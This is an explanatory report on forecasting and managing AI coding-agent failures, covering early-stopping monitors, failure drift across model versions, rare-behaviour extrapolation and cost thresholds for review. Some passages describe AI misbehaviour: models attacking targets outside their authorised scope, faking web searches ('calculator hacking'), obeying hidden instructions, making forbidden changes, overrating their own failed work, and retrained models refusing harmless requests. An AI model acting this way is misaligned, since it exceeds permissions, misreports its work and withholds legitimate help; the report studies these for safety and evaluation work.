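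The test of early stopping used the rebuilt monitor to judge each Laguna-XS.2 run after five turns. The stopping thresholds were chosen on half of the 500 tasks and tested on the other half. Early stopping alone solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than ranking the tasks did, depending on the budget, and no more than taking them in turn. Adding the monitor to a ranking solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than the ranking alone, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

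They then simulated better monitors to see how accurate one would need to be. With a budget of ten million tokens, stopping runs after five turns helped only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84. With five million, the threshold was about 0.93. Real monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 after five turns. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. This is probably because a good ranking puts tasks the agent nearly always solves first, so a run under a small budget includes few failures to stop.

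The firm shouldn't expect to multiply its own output by 3.5. The rankings used each task's average token use, calculated from all of the agent's recorded runs, while the policy that took tasks in turn ignored it, so some of the gain probably came from choosing tasks that needed few tokens. The difficulty estimates came from another model's attempts at the same tasks. The firm has to estimate difficulty from tickets that no agent has tried, which is much less accurate. The experiments also replayed old runs, all on programming tasks. They support using a difficulty forecast to decide which tasks to give tokens to first, but they don't show how much a forecast based on task descriptions would increase output.

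### Systems that save money by stopping early

Several papers report savings from early stopping. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to monitor coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The model reads the issue and the agent's latest eight steps. They set its threshold so that it would stop about 5% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Across four agents, it saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens.

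Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues attribute much of the difference between this monitor's results and their own to timing, because the monitor raises no alarms in the first 20 steps. Its training data also included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task, and test results for unfinished code. These would help it learn to recognize failing runs as well as hard tasks. Even so, a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4% of one agent's tokens, compared with 20.4% for the monitor.

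Saving tokens is also a different goal from solving more tasks. For that agent, 13.4% of runs were stopped, and about a quarter of those would have succeeded. On a backlog of 200 tickets, the firm would save a fifth of its tokens but lose about six finished tickets. That could be worthwhile if it had other tickets to use the tokens on. A fair test would compare stopping runs with avoiding the tickets ranked hardest from the start, since some of the saving may come from stopping runs on tasks that a difficulty forecast would have flagged.

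*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has another goal, which is to estimate a benchmark score in fewer steps. It stops a run as soon as it can confidently predict success or failure, and records the prediction as the result. This cut steps by 13% to 26% across three benchmarks, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. On SWE-bench Verified, it shifted agents' scores by an average of 1.1 percentage points. A mistaken stop makes the score slightly wrong, but it doesn't cause anyone to lose finished work.

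Recognising hard tasks legitimately helps for this purpose. EarlyEval trains on other agents' runs on the same benchmark, so it can learn which tasks agents usually fail. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran it on SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything. Its within-task AUROC was exactly 0.5 at that point and no higher than 0.52 after five steps. The firm could use such a system to compare two agents cheaply, but not to decide which customer's bug fix to abandon.

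The choice of metric can also make early stopping look better or worse. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses cost per solved task, which is the total cost, including the monitor's, divided by the number of tasks solved. On one set of SWE-bench Pro tasks, the monitor cut cost per solved task by 24.2% but kept only 72.2% of the runs that would have succeeded. Together, these figures imply that total spending fell by about 45% and the number of solved tasks by 28%. On SWE-bench Verified, the monitor kept 99% of the same agent's successes but caught only 5% of the failures and cut cost per solved task by 4.5%.

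Outside programming, *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports larger savings from probes of a model's internal state. In its strongest results, stopping early cut generated tokens by 60.2% in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and by 54.9% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a target of keeping 90% of successful runs. In *BAGEN* (2026), agents judged whether they could still finish. Stopping runs that the agents judged they couldn't finish saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failing runs, but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 points. Neither paper's savings show whether the signal that a run would fail came from the run itself or from the difficulty of the task.

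### When an alarm should lead to action

Correctly predicting a failure helps only if the response does more good than harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a model that predicted failure during a run with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, they either undid the agent's last action or gave the agent a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, intervening cut one agent's success rate by at least 25 percentage points and barely changed another's.

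They explain the result with three numbers: the agent's usual failure rate $p$, the share $r$ of failures that the intervention rescues, and the share $d$ of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time. Interventions rescued about 12% of the failures and ruined about 56% of the successes, so the success rate rose by about 4.5 points. If interventions had the same effects on an agent with the firm's 30% failure rate, its success rate would fall by about 36 points. The firm's rescue and ruin rates would probably be different, but it can estimate them on a few dozen tickets before turning such a monitor on.

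The restarts that Wang and colleagues tested show the same trade-off. For one agent, they let the monitor stop about 39 of every 100 runs, of which 23 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. They then restarted those tasks, either from scratch or with the option to reuse the stopped run's code edits. The first three rows below follow from the rates they report.

| Per 100 tasks | Restart from nothing | Restart with earlier edits |
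|---|---|---|
| Failures rescued | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Successes lost | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Net gain | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

More than half of the advantage of keeping the edits came from undoing the monitor's false alarms. The larger gain also required much more computing, so it doesn't contradict the finding that stopping runs did not help within a fixed budget.

Whether a retry is worthwhile depends on why the run failed. Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, distinguish a task most models fail, a model that fails many tasks, and an unlucky attempt at a task the model can solve. Retrying makes sense only in the last case. In 3,492 coding runs by seven models, their predictors did not measurably improve a forecast that already included the task's difficulty and the model's ability. Assunção also worked on the study by Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues,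 so the two studies aren't fully independent.

Unlucky attempts are common. In a separate collection of repeated runs by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attribute 53% of the variation in outcomes to the task and 42% to differences between runs. Suppose, as in their simplest example, that half of the firm's tickets are easy, with a 90% chance of success on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. Nine in ten failures will occur on hard tickets, where another attempt will probably fail too. But if a ticket that was forecast to be easy fails, the firm should usually run it again before asking an engineer to take over.

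## When past failures stop predicting new ones

If the firm replaces the model behind its agent, its 2,000 logs will be from an agent it no longer uses. Premise 4 is that the link between task features and failure holds for new tasks and later agents. Forecasts are already less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks, even when the agents stay the same. They can also go out of date when agents improve, when a developer trains away a known failure, or when an agent fails in a way nobody has logged.

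### Weaknesses that disappeared

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles about coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) says the puzzles were designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0%. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 95.0% for the model of that name. A forecast based on o3's record would have given each puzzle a 97% risk of failure, which was far too high for GPT-6 Astra 16 months later.

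OpenAI reports its own model's best score across effort settings, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But in the same table, four other recent models, three of them from Anthropic, score 89.2% to 92.5%.

A weakness that has lasted for years can still disappear. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. Systems usually solved puzzles that needed one simple transformation and rarely solved those that needed several steps of abstract reasoning. OpenAI's table now shows five models scoring 97.5% or higher on ARC-AGI-1. With so few failures left, the number of steps a puzzle needs is little help in telling hard puzzles from easy ones.

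A change of scaffold can remove failures too. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small interactive worlds whose rules the agent must discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in the organisation's standard scaffold and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests. A catalogue of failures from the standard scaffold would have included many that a different scaffold could prevent.

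### From one model to its successor

Progress on ordinary coding work has been slower and less even. The table shows how far two successive OpenAI models fell short of a full score on the coding tests that OpenAI reports.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 62.7% | 42.1% |
| OpenAI's database migration tasks | 57.3% | 36.1% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 52.5% | 46.7% |
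| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended | 39.4% | 35.5% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 27.3% | 25.9% |

A forecast that reused Sol's failure rates would have overestimated Astra's failures on database migrations by more than half but been nearly right on DeepSWE. The tests' order of difficulty carried over better from Sol to Astra, with a rank correlation of 0.7. Five tests are too few to be sure, but the firm should expect its old failure rates to become inaccurate sooner than its ranking of tasks by difficulty.

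The kinds of error can change as well. In *Incident-Arena* (2026), ten models tried to repair faults in computer systems and failed 1,948 times. GPT-5.6 Terra made forbidden changes in a quarter to a third of its failures. The two GPT-6 models did so in about a tenth of theirs, but in a quarter to a third they ran out of time before declaring the repair finished. The study doesn't fully separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Still, a firm that watched only for forbidden changes after upgrading from Terra to GPT-6 would have missed a more common error.

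Other weaknesses have lasted. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared three new models with their predecessors and found that the share of general tasks completed in all three attempts rose by only 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points. When models failed a task in all three attempts, the most common reason (21.9%) was acting on an assumption without reading the data supplied. Choosing the wrong tool accounted for just 2.5%. In 2025, Song and colleagues found that more than a quarter of older models' failures were failures to gather information. The two studies define the error differently, but it seems to have persisted in newer models.

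Huang and colleagues ran ProbeLLM, their automated search for failures, on successive models. Some groups of failures disappeared in newer models and others persisted. The newer models also failed on narrower topics, such as a specialised kind of spectroscopy for GPT-5.2.

An upgraded model can also fail at tasks its predecessor handled. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied questions that an old model answered correctly and its successor got wrong. They tested five updates of small open models, each of which raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. If the new errors fell on questions that the old model only just got right, its low confidence on those questions should have predicted them. Low confidence predicted the new errors better on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam (AUROC 0.74 to 0.84), than on HumanEval, a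 set of short programming problems (0.44 to 0.64), though each update produced only 10 to 17 new errors on HumanEval.

A sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, raised accuracy by 29 points. The AUROC for this update on MMLU-Pro was 0.30, so the new errors tended to fall on questions where the old model had been confident. This estimate is rough because Llama 2 answered few questions correctly. None of these models worked as agents, but the results give the firm a reason to recheck tickets that its old agent handled well. Small upgrades need checking too, because *MUSCLE* (2024) found more of these reversals when the new model was only slightly better.

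A catalogue of failures is more likely to carry over between closely related models. *CritICL* (2026) compared how often different reasoning errors occurred in small and large models. The small models' combined error profile had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the large model's profile in the Qwen family and 0.88 in the Llama family, but the match was much weaker between families. *FailureScope* (2026) predicted each of 17 models' failures from the results of the others, with an average AUROC of 0.84 (range 0.51 to 1.00). Models with few recorded results were the hardest to predict. Neither study tested how well an old model's failures predict those of a later generation, which is what the firm needs to know.

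Narrowly defined failure patterns carry over less from one agent to another. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extended ProbeLLM to agents and collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and scaffold. It sorted them by cause into 565 narrow groups, only 27 of which contained failures from more than one combination. Of the nine pairs of agents that differed only in scaffold or model version, four shared at least one group, compared with 26 of the other 181 pairs. A developer can use a description such as "plans the required call but never issues it" to decide what to repair, but it may fit only one agent. A broad heading such as "incomplete work" will fit the next agent too, but it is much less useful for predicting which tickets are risky.

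### Naming a failure invites its removal

Once a weakness is published, developers can work on fixing it. The 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2, for example, drew 1,455 teams. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) shows how quickly developers might now remove a failure they can measure.

This study, conducted largely at Anthropic, covered ten failures, including deception, caving to a user's false belief and obeying instructions hidden in a document. These are faults of conduct rather than errors in completing a task. The main experiments used open models with only a few billion parameters. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing and testing ways to retrain the model. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the retrained models on three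 to five benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly damaged mathematics, general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures, and the leading method for each also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original deception score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison favours the agents. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of its behaviour, close to the released version's 72%. So a failure rate measured one week could be out of date the next, at least for failures with good tests.

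A repair may remove the mechanism behind a failure or only the listed examples, depending partly on what the developer measures. When Chen and colleagues had a team of agents optimise against a single benchmark for hidden instructions, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2.0% and widened it by 11.9%. Three more teams each worked on a single benchmark of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, but its best method made almost no difference on average on the three it hadn't seen.

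A narrow repair can also introduce a new failure. On two of the jailbreak benchmarks, the methods that closed most of the gap also made the model refuse harmless requests. In the worst case, the retrained model complied with only 6% of them. The researchers had a check that rejected such methods. Without one, a developer could mark a failure in its catalogue as fixed without noticing that the repair had caused another that wasn't listed.

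One of the methods for deception shows how to address the mechanism behind an error. The small model could name Australia's capital when asked plainly, but repeated a false answer when the prompt contained one. Training it to ignore added text would have stopped this error, but could also have made it ignore legitimate instructions. The agents instead trained it on pairs of prompts that were identical except for whether the planted statement was true, so the model could learn only from the statement's truth.

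The gains on unseen benchmarks suggest that the broader repairs fixed more than the listed examples. But Chen and colleagues didn't test whether those gains would last through extensive further training on other tasks, so a repaired failure could return in a later version.

OpenAI based one of its tests on an earlier incident. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible hacking task attacks something outside its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large improvement on the test, but it is weaker evidence of improvement in settings that don't resemble the incident.

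### Kinds of failure that nobody has logged

The logs can give a rough idea of how many kinds of failure they are missing. Suppose the engineers sort 200 failures into kinds, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind:

$$\hat P_{\text{new}} = \frac{N_1}{N} = \frac{12}{200} = 6\%.$$

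Here $N$ is the number of failures and $N_1$ is the number that are one of a kind. To see why this works, remove one of the 200 failures at random and treat it as the next to arrive. It will look new if none of the other 199 is of the same kind, and that is true of exactly 12 of the 200. In general, if kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of all failures, the expected number of one-offs is

$$E[N_1] = N\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^{N-1}.$$

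Dividing by $N$ gives the chance that a failure belongs to a kind missing from the $N-1$ others.

The firm had forecast 57 failures in its backlog of 200 tickets. If 6% of those are of a new kind, the engineers should expect three or four such failures. The estimate doesn't show which tickets will produce them or how much harm they will do. It is also imprecise, since chance could easily have produced 6 or 18 one-offs instead of 12, and the estimate would then have been 3% or 9%.

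The estimate also depends on how finely the engineers divide the failures. When Huang and colleagues switched off a rule in ProbeAgent that stops loosely related failures from merging, 961 failures fell into 23 groups, one of which held 650. At most 21 of the failures could then be one-offs, so the estimate would be at most about 2%. Under the strictest grouping they report, 627 groups held a single failure, and the estimate would be 50% or more. ProbeAgent searches for failures instead of sampling them at random, so neither figure is a real forecast. But because the estimate can vary this much, the engineers should decide how to group failures before they count them.

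The estimate assumes that new failures come from the same source as the old ones and that each failure is independent of the others. Repeated runs of one ticket aren't independent, because an odd ticket can produce the same unusual error twice, and that error is then no longer counted as a one-off. The engineers should count each kind of failure only once per ticket.

The estimated share of failures that will be of new kinds is more seriously wrong when the work changes. Suppose a quarter of the next failures come from database migrations, which the logs barely contain, and half of those are of new kinds. If the old estimate of 6% still holds for the rest, the true share is 0.75 × 6% + 0.25 × 50%, or 17%. The engineers couldn't have learned the 50% from the 200 old failures. A new agent causes the same problem on familiar work, because it changes how common each kind of failure is and can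 add kinds that the old agent never produced.

Familiar hazards can also cause new failures when they occur together. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models on tasks with one added hazard, such as a fault in an app, and on versions with several. Of the failures in the combined versions, 18.9% did not appear in any of the matching single-hazard runs. Some of these may be due only to normal variation between runs, but the firm should be cautious about a ticket that combines risks it has seen only separately.

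In 2026, agents also acted outside their assigned scope in ways that catalogues of task errors do not cover. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal how serious this behavior was in its models.

### Extrapolating to rare failures

Other failures are of a known kind but too rare to show up in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict these for models that answer single prompts. For each test prompt, they measured its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows a particular bad behaviour. A prompt with a probability of one in 10,000 will nearly always look safe when tried once. But they could use the largest probabilities in a small test to estimate how high the largest is likely to be in a bigger set of prompts.

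They convert each probability $p$ to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Let $\psi_n$ be the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. For many distributions, extreme value theory implies that the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against $\log n$:

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b.$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts, $n$. Along this line, each tenfold increase in $n$ shrinks $-\log p$ by the same factor.

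Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 typically has a probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, to about 2.7 at 10,000 and 1.8 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although no prompt in the original test did so more than once in 10,000.

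Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

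The forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when users bring new kinds of work or adapt their prompts to the model. The method also can't warn of an unknown kind of failure, because someone must have named the behaviour in advance and be able to detect it.

Another obstacle for the firm is the number of test runs it would need. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a given output directly from the model. To learn how likely an agent is to wipe a database during a migration, the firm would have to run the whole job many times on a disposable copy. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often language models give harmful responses using fewer samples. The method steers the model towards the rare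 behaviour, so that examples appear more often, and then corrects the estimate for the steering. A developer with access to the model's internals could try this, but a firm that rents its model usually couldn't.

### Conditions that could defeat any agent

The best reason to keep using old failure patterns is that some of them come from the task more than the agent. If a ticket asks for a customer's new tax rate and nobody has recorded it anywhere the agent can look, a more capable model won't find it either. The Django task whose description left out necessary information may be another example.

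There is some evidence for conditions like this among language models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) made increasingly severe changes to questions. Four models of very different strength handled the milder changes fairly well, but all four failed almost completely when a question had an impossible premise. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models agree more in their errors. Shared errors would make sense if hard questions stay hard as models improve, but they could also come from similar training data or mistakes in the answer key.

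Missing information guarantees failure only if the agent cannot get it. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the firm's new agent asks the customer for the tax rate and gets a reply, the ticket is no longer a likely failure. The engineers should therefore describe the condition as missing information that nobody will be available to supply.

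The firm's main pattern, the late constraint, seems less likely to last, because it depends on the agent losing an early instruction. OpenAI has added an experimental feature to its coding scaffold, Codex, that lets Astra keep notes and search earlier parts of a long job, including the original requirements. OpenAI gives no failure rates for this feature on tickets like the firm's. But if it works as described, the agent will no longer lose early instructions, and tickets with a late constraint may stop being much riskier than others.

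The engineers can't tell from one agent's logs which patterns will last because, as *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out, a single model's errors also reflect its own weaknesses. The firm could give a sample of its tickets to a second agent with a different model and scaffold. If the second agent also fails more often on tickets with a certain condition, the engineers have a better reason to keep that condition on their list after an upgrade.

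### Dating a pattern and retesting it

A recorded pattern should include a date and the name of the agent it came from. The firm's entry for late constraints might read: "125 failures in 250 runs with the feature, 175 in 750 without; logs from January to December; model and scaffold versions as listed; last confirmed in March." The entry should also list the kinds of tickets the logs covered, so that nobody applies the rate to work the agent had never tried.

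*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a paper on giving psychological tests to language models, warns that "reliability evidence expires with each new version". But it also reports that one model's personality scores stayed stable across two versions over about four months. The engineers should therefore retest a failure pattern when a new version arrives, rather than discard it. They should also retest when they change the scaffold, tools or prompts, when they give the agent a new kind of work, and after anyone claims to have fixed the error.

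The engineers could start with a small retest by setting aside 30 tickets with a late constraint and 30 without, then running the new agent once on each. At the old failure rate of 50%, the agent would be expected to fail on 15 of the tickets with a late constraint. It would fail on ten or fewer only about 5% of the time, so a result that low would suggest that the old rate is out of date.

The engineers can check whether the pattern still holds by comparing tickets with and without the feature. Suppose the new agent fails 8 of the 30 tickets with a late constraint and 4 of the 30 without one. Both rates have roughly halved, so the feature may still be useful for ranking tickets even though the old probabilities are wrong. With so few failures, chance could explain the gap between the two rates, and the engineers would have to run more tickets before relying on the feature.

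At least some of the retest tickets should be new, because a repair may have fixed only the listed examples. ProbeAgent generates what Huang and colleagues call sibling tasks, which keep the suspected condition but change the subject, the data or the output format. They counted an error as a general behaviour if they had run at least three siblings and it recurred in two-thirds or more of them. Of the 119 explanations they tested, 20 met this standard, and for 48 the error didn't recur in any sibling. For the other 51, the error recurred too seldom or there were too few siblings to judge. These tests used the same agent that had made the original error, so the engineers should try siblings on their current agent before checking whether a pattern holds for its replacement.

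## Using the predictions before deployment

For each ticket in its backlog, the firm can let the agent work unchecked, have someone review the result, use another model, or give the ticket to an engineer. The best choice depends on how likely the agent is to fail and how serious a failure would be.

### When delegation pays

Suppose an engineer completes a ticket for 50, a run of the agent costs 5, and a failure that nobody notices costs 400. (The figures are invented.) If the agent fails with probability $p$, an unreviewed run costs $5 + 400p$ on average. That is less than the engineer's 50 only if

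$$p < \frac{50-5}{400} = 11.25\%.$$

If a review costs 15 and catches every failure, and an engineer redoes the failed tickets, the average cost is $5 + 15 + 50p$, which is below 50 when $p$ is below 60%. Review lowers the average cost once $p$ exceeds 15/350, or 4.3%, because each failure caught saves 350. The 11.25% limit therefore applies only when nobody can review the work.

| Chance of failure | Agent, no review | Agent with review | Engineer | Cheapest |
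|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13 | 21 | 50 | No review |
| 8% | 37 | 24 | 50 | Review |
| 16% | 69 | 28 | 50 | Review |
| 40% | 165 | 40 | 50 | Review |
| 70% | 285 | 55 | 50 | Engineer |

These limits apply to the probability of failure, so ranking tasks correctly by difficulty isn't enough. Suppose the firm has no reviewer and forecasts an 8% failure rate for some kind of ticket when the true rate is 16%. It expects to pay 37 per ticket and save 13, but it pays 69 and loses 19. The firm's own logs could easily produce this error, because if customers report only half of the agent's failures, the logs will count the other half as successes.

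The limits also depend on how reliable the engineers and reviewers are. If 3% of the engineers' tickets contain an unnoticed failure, the 11.25% limit rises to 14.25%. If reviewers catch only 80% of failures, the 60% limit falls to 25%.

A language model may be a poor reviewer of its own work. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) describes a task that the small model Qwen3.5-9B completed in one of 32 attempts. When the model judged those attempts itself, it rated 31 as successes. A much stronger model, GLM-5.2, picked out the one that had worked.

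A stronger model could also do the ticket itself. Suppose it costs 20 per run instead of 5. Without review, it is worth using if it lowers the chance of failure by more than 3.75 percentage points. With a perfect reviewer, each failure costs only 50, so it would have to lower the chance by more than 30 points.

The firm should first test the kinds of ticket it hopes to leave unreviewed, especially the most numerous, because forecast errors cost more there. If the true failure rate is 8 points above the forecast, an unreviewed ticket costs 32 more than expected, while a reviewed one costs only 4 more. Adaptive testing would choose different tasks because its purpose is to measure ability.

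### When a rare failure costs too much

The 400 is an average, and the cost of a failure can vary far more between tickets than the chance of failure does. The table shows how the limits change with that cost if everything else stays the same.

| Cost of an unnoticed failure | Unreviewed agent beats engineer below | Review beats no review above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 30% |
| 400 | 11.25% | 4.3% |
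| 5,000 | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 50,000 | 0.09% | 0.03% |

In the earlier example, the agent fails a database migration one time in fifty. If a failure costs 50,000, an unreviewed run costs 1,005 on average. Even with a reviewer who catches 95% of failures in time, the average is 71, which is more than the 50 it costs to have the engineer do the migration. A bug fix that the agent fails 40% of the time costs only 40 with a perfect review. The firm should therefore give the bug fix to the agent and the migration to the engineer.

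Review helps only if it happens before the agent does damage. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes that developers base how closely they monitor an agent on the stakes, whether its actions are reversible, and how much its design allows it to do. It classes payments, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in an isolated test environment as reversible. These categories are based on judgement and the paper gives no failure rates for them, but the firm can apply them before a run. For instance, the agent could write the migration and test it on a copy of the database, and an engineer could review it before running it on the real one.

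### Testing the forecast on part of the backlog

Before acting on its forecast, the firm should check it against new results. The engineers label all 200 tickets for two features, a late constraint and an expected length of more than two hours. They write down a failure rate for each of the four resulting groups, using the rates from their logs. They then draw 60 tickets at random, some from every group, run the agent once on each, and check every result. (The figures are invented.)

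| Ticket | In backlog | Tested | Failures forecast | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, late constraint | 16 | 8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Long, no late constraint | 32 | 12 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Short, late constraint | 24 | 10 | 4.3 | 5 |
| Short, no late constraint | 128 | 30 | 5.8 | 12 |

The engineers forecast 13.9 failures in the three riskier groups and observed 14. The group they expected to be easiest, which contains most of the backlog, had twice as many failures as forecast. If the forecast were right, 12 or more failures would occur there by chance less than 1% of the time. The engineers would have missed this discrepancy if they had tested only the riskier groups.

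If a firm tests the agent only on tickets that look hard, it can find false alarms, where the agent succeeds after all, but not failures on tickets that looked easy. Those failures are more serious because the firm is most likely to skip review on such tickets.

Next, the engineers read the records of the failed runs. Eight of the 30 easy-looking tickets were chores in the firm's web tools, and the agent failed all eight because its account lacked permission to make changes. It failed four of the other 22, or 18%, close to the forecast of 19%. The old logs contained few such chores, and neither feature captured whether the agent had that permission.

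The engineers should add access as a feature. Raising every forecast by about a third would match the total of 26 failures, but it would make three good forecasts worse to correct one bad one. If the forecasts for all the groups were wrong in the same direction, the engineers could multiply the odds of failure by the same factor in every group, which keeps the ranking intact. For example, the correction that turns 8% into 16% turns 40% into about 59%.

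The firm can now decide what to do with the 140 untested tickets.

- Engineers take the 24 remaining web chores until someone fixes the agent's account and tests it again.
- Engineers also take the eight long tickets with a late constraint, because the agent saves nothing at a failure rate of 60%.
- The agent does the other 108, with review.
- The firm can drop the review for short tickets with no late constraint if an unnoticed failure would cost only 100. At a 19% failure rate, these cost 24 without review and 30 with it.

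If every unnoticed failure cost 400, the original forecast would have saved nothing, because all four failure rates lie between 4.3% and 60%, where using the agent with review costs no more than any other option. A forecast saves money only when it puts tickets on different sides of a limit. The original forecast helps with cheap failures, because the 30% limit separates short tickets without a late constraint (19%) from those with one (43%).

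The test also cost less than giving all 60 tickets to engineers, at 2,500 compared with 3,000. Running and reviewing the tickets cost 1,200, and redoing the 26 failures cost 1,300.

However, 60 tickets are too few to show that a failure rate is very low. To be 95% confident that the rate for one kind of ticket is below 11.25%, the firm would need 26 tickets in a row without a failure. For 4.3%, it would need 69. The firm would be safer reviewing every ticket at first and stopping only for kinds of ticket with a long enough record. The reviews would also produce reliable labels.

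The firm should keep logging successes as well as failures, because it can't calculate failure rates without both. It should also check a random sample of unreviewed work, since unnoticed failures will be logged as successes. It should occasionally run the agent on copies of the kinds of ticket it gives to engineers, or it will never find out whether the agent has become able to do them. It should test the agent again whenever the model or scaffold changes.

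### What developers report doing

In its January 2026 guidance, Anthropic advises teams to begin their tests with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as those in the bug tracker and support queue. Teams should prioritize the failures that affect users most. When an agent passes nearly all the tasks in a set, the team can keep them as regression tests, which check that later versions still work.

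A test set built only from failures has the same weakness as a pilot that tests only hard tickets. Anthropic therefore recommends also testing cases where a behaviour should not occur. It reports that its tests of web search in Claude included both questions that required a search and questions the model should answer from memory, because a model tested only on the first kind might learn to search for almost everything. Including both kinds makes the tests fairer, but a pass rate on chosen tasks still doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary work.

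Anthropic also recommends reading the records of runs before trusting a score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. Its score rose to 95% after a researcher fixed faulty grading, clarified unclear tasks, and used a less restrictive scaffold.

OpenAI has published forecasts that it later checked. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each, and had an unreleased model write a new one. They measured how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their predictions before looking at the rates after release.

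The representative sample correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common more often than OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Among the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the representative sample was right in 12 and the challenging prompts in 7. This supports including ordinary tickets in a pilot, although the comparison covered only disallowed content, such as sexual material.

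The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the true ones, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. The firm should therefore give the agent the same tools and permissions in its pilot as it will have in real use, even if the pilot uses copies of the data.

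Most of this evidence comes from single chat replies, whereas an agent's next step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original run. In a separate test, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 runs of OpenAI's coding agent and had a language model simulate its tools' responses. When that model could consult the original run, the code and other records, a second model could barely tell the simulated runs from real ones. The approach is therefore promising for agents, though realistic simulations can still produce inaccurate forecasts.

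OpenAI says it has started using these simulations in its pre-release safety reviews. Its alignment team also describes using AI judges to search past conversations for signs of misbehaviour and group what they find into themes, which resembles building a catalogue from live use.

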